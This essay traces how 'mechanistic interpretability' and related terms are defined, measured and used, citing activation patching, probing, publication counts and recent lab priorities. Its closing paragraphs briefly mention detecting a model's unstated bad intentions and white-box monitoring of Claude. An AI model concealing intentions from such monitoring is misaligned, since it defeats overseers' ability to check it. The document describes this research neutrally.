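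If the score rises to 0.7, that one unit has restored $(0.7 - 0.3)/(0.8 - 0.3)$, or 80%, of the difference, even though the input describes an applicant with no missed payments. So the unit carries information about missed payments that the rest of the network uses. If the score stays at 0.3, this unit alone makes no difference. The researchers can repeat the test on other units to gradually map the part of the network that matters for this decision, which they call a circuit.

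Unlike LIME, activation patching shows where the network handles the information. It does not show that the unit responds only to missed payments, and often the unit will respond to other things too. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe "polysemantic" neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as a major challenge for the field.

Even the word "feature" changes meaning here. It refers to something the network represents internally, such as a curve in a picture, rather than a fact about an applicant, and researchers have to discover it.

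### Four meanings in four years

By 2024 the term had spread so widely that Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguished four uses of it:

- In the narrow technical sense, it means finding causal mechanisms inside a network, as in the patching experiment.
- In the broad technical sense, it means any study of a network's internals, including studies that only describe them.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it means work by people from a particular community, many of whom came to the subject through concern about the dangers of advanced AI.
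- In the broad cultural sense, it means all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The narrow technical sense requires a description of a causal mechanism. One of the best-known findings in the field provides an example. Given the sequence ABABA, a language model can predict B using "induction heads", parts of the model that find an earlier A and identify what came after it. Some researchers have proposed an even narrower definition, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. An account of induction heads alone would not meet it, because somebody would still have to explain how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it turns the result into a prediction.

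The cultural senses came about because two groups were working on the same problem. Researchers in language processing had been studying the insides of neural networks since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, started in 2018, and ACL, the main conference in the field, created a track for "Interpretability and Analysis" in 2020. Olah's approach was new in computer vision, where saliency maps dominated. But when his group turned to language models in 2021, researchers there were already using similar methods.

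Mechanistic interpretability researchers and language researchers hardly read each other's work at first. Until mid-2023, most work under the name "mechanistic interpretability" appeared on blogs and forums, which many language researchers did not follow. When it began to appear at conferences, some language researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools. Jacob Andreas, one of these critics, wrote in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to depend mainly on the authors' social network.

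Some classifications support him. In an influential 2022 guide, Neel Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the method, which had used it to edit facts stored in a language model. Olah had invented the name to exclude saliency maps, but researchers who call their work mechanistic have since taken up methods from the same family.

Many language researchers nevertheless adopted the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this was partly because funders were supporting mechanistic interpretability and new researchers were asking to work on it. Fuzzy-logic researchers had taken up "explainable artificial intelligence" in much the same way.

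Researchers have also applied the name "mechanistic interpretability" to work much older than the term, as they did with "XAI". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes research from the 1980s and 1990s in the field's history. Its examples include methods that extracted simple machines, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, from trained neural networks. In the 1990s this was considered a kind of rule extraction. A reader of recent surveys could find the same papers described as early explainable AI in one and early mechanistic interpretability in another.

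### Attempts to define it again

Recent surveys have tried to make the term more precise, but their definitions differ. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, acknowledge that researchers use it inconsistently. They require a mechanistic analysis to examine the inside of the model and to support a causal claim by changing something there. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define the term as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and they explicitly include methods that only observe the network.

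The two definitions differ on probing, for example. A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal values of a network. If it can predict from the second layer of the bank's network whether an applicant has missed payments, the layer contains that information, though the network may not use it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka count probing as a mechanistic method, but Barez and colleagues count it only if the researchers then alter the information and see whether the decision changes.

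Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose that mechanistic interpretability should produce explanations that are causal and falsifiable, among other conditions. An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. These conditions are much stricter than common usage, and many papers that use the label would probably not meet them.

The loose usage matters because it covers claims of different strength. If researchers push a network's internal values in some direction and the network becomes more polite, they have found a way to change its behaviour but have not shown how it produces politeness. Barez and colleagues point out that papers that change behaviour and papers that explain how a network produces it appear under the same name.

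### How large is the field?

In Web of Science, "mechanistic interpretability" had 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024, far fewer than the 1,963 for "explainable artificial intelligence". Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify the 617 conference papers in their sample, and it labelled 19% as being about mechanistic interpretability. That is about 117 papers from three conferences in 2023 and 2024, compared with 32 in all of Web of Science for the same years.

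Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give reasons for the low database count. Authors may do this kind of work without knowing or using the name, and much of the research appeared on blogs that the databases do not cover. The search also returns papers that have nothing to do with the insides of neural networks, because doctors and biologists use "mechanistic" for their own models. One such paper combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of brain tumours. Searches for early papers on "interpretability" also miss relevant work and return unrelated papers.

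In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a stricter method than Moshkovitz and her co-authors. They assigned topics to 80,814 papers from five large conferences, based on titles and, where available, authors' keywords. Papers on mechanistic interpretability grew 3.7-fold to reach 100 in 2025, but that was only about 0.5% of the 19,800 papers the five conferences published that year. The method would probably have missed any paper on the subject that did not name it.

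Older methods remain more common in practice. Of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 24 had used feature attribution, which includes LIME and SHAP. But only 18% of the 617 research papers were about feature attribution and saliency maps, slightly fewer than were about mechanistic interpretability. So people who learned the vocabulary from research conferences would have a different idea of the field than people who learned it at work.

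### "Interpretability" in 2026

The groups that made the term "mechanistic interpretability" popular have since moved away from the goal it was coined for. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al.) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". This means working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measuring whether the team's methods help.

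Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its tasks include finding out why a model misbehaved and detecting bad intentions that the model does not state.

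Both teams still call their work interpretability, so the word in Lindsey's title covers investigations of particular incidents as well as the search for complete mechanisms. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses the word in much the same way and credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts to understand how models work internally.

At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, interpretability is the study of some of the most complicated black-box models. This is almost the reverse of Rudin's usage, which reserves the word for models that people can follow by design. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's survey contains both usages. In a table, they reserve "interpretable" for models that are transparent by design, but a page later they classify mechanistic interpretability as a post-hoc approach. Moshkovitz and colleagues are more consistent. They list mechanistic interpretability under XAI and don't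 treat it as work on interpretable models.

The mechanistic researchers did not take the word "interpretability" from Rudin. Lipton's 2016 paper already included post-hoc explanation under the term, and language researchers were using it for studies of trained networks while Rudin was still arguing for a narrower definition. Many people continued to use the word more broadly than she proposed.

Her argument about fidelity also applies less directly to this work. She was criticizing second models that copy a network's answers, while activation patching tests the network itself and can show that a particular unit affected a decision. But some mechanistic methods replace part of the network with a simpler version and study the replacement. Researchers then have to show that the replacement works the same way as the original, just as the bank would with its summary.

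There is also some overlap with Rudin's approach. Barez and colleagues describe ways to train networks with far fewer active connections, which people can trace more easily, and call this "interpretability by design". They also say that networks that have to pass their calculations through concepts chosen by people could count as mechanistic. For example, a bank's model could first estimate whether an applicant is "overcommitted" and then base its decision on that estimate.

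The same confusion now affects the phrase "white box". Mumuni and Mumuni use it for models that people can understand without help, such as small decision trees. Lindsey uses it for a model that people can look inside, even if they don't yet understand most of what they find. Lindsey's "white-box monitoring" of Claude, Anthropic's language model, means inspecting the values inside the network while it works, whereas "black-box" monitoring means reading only the model's answers and written reasoning.
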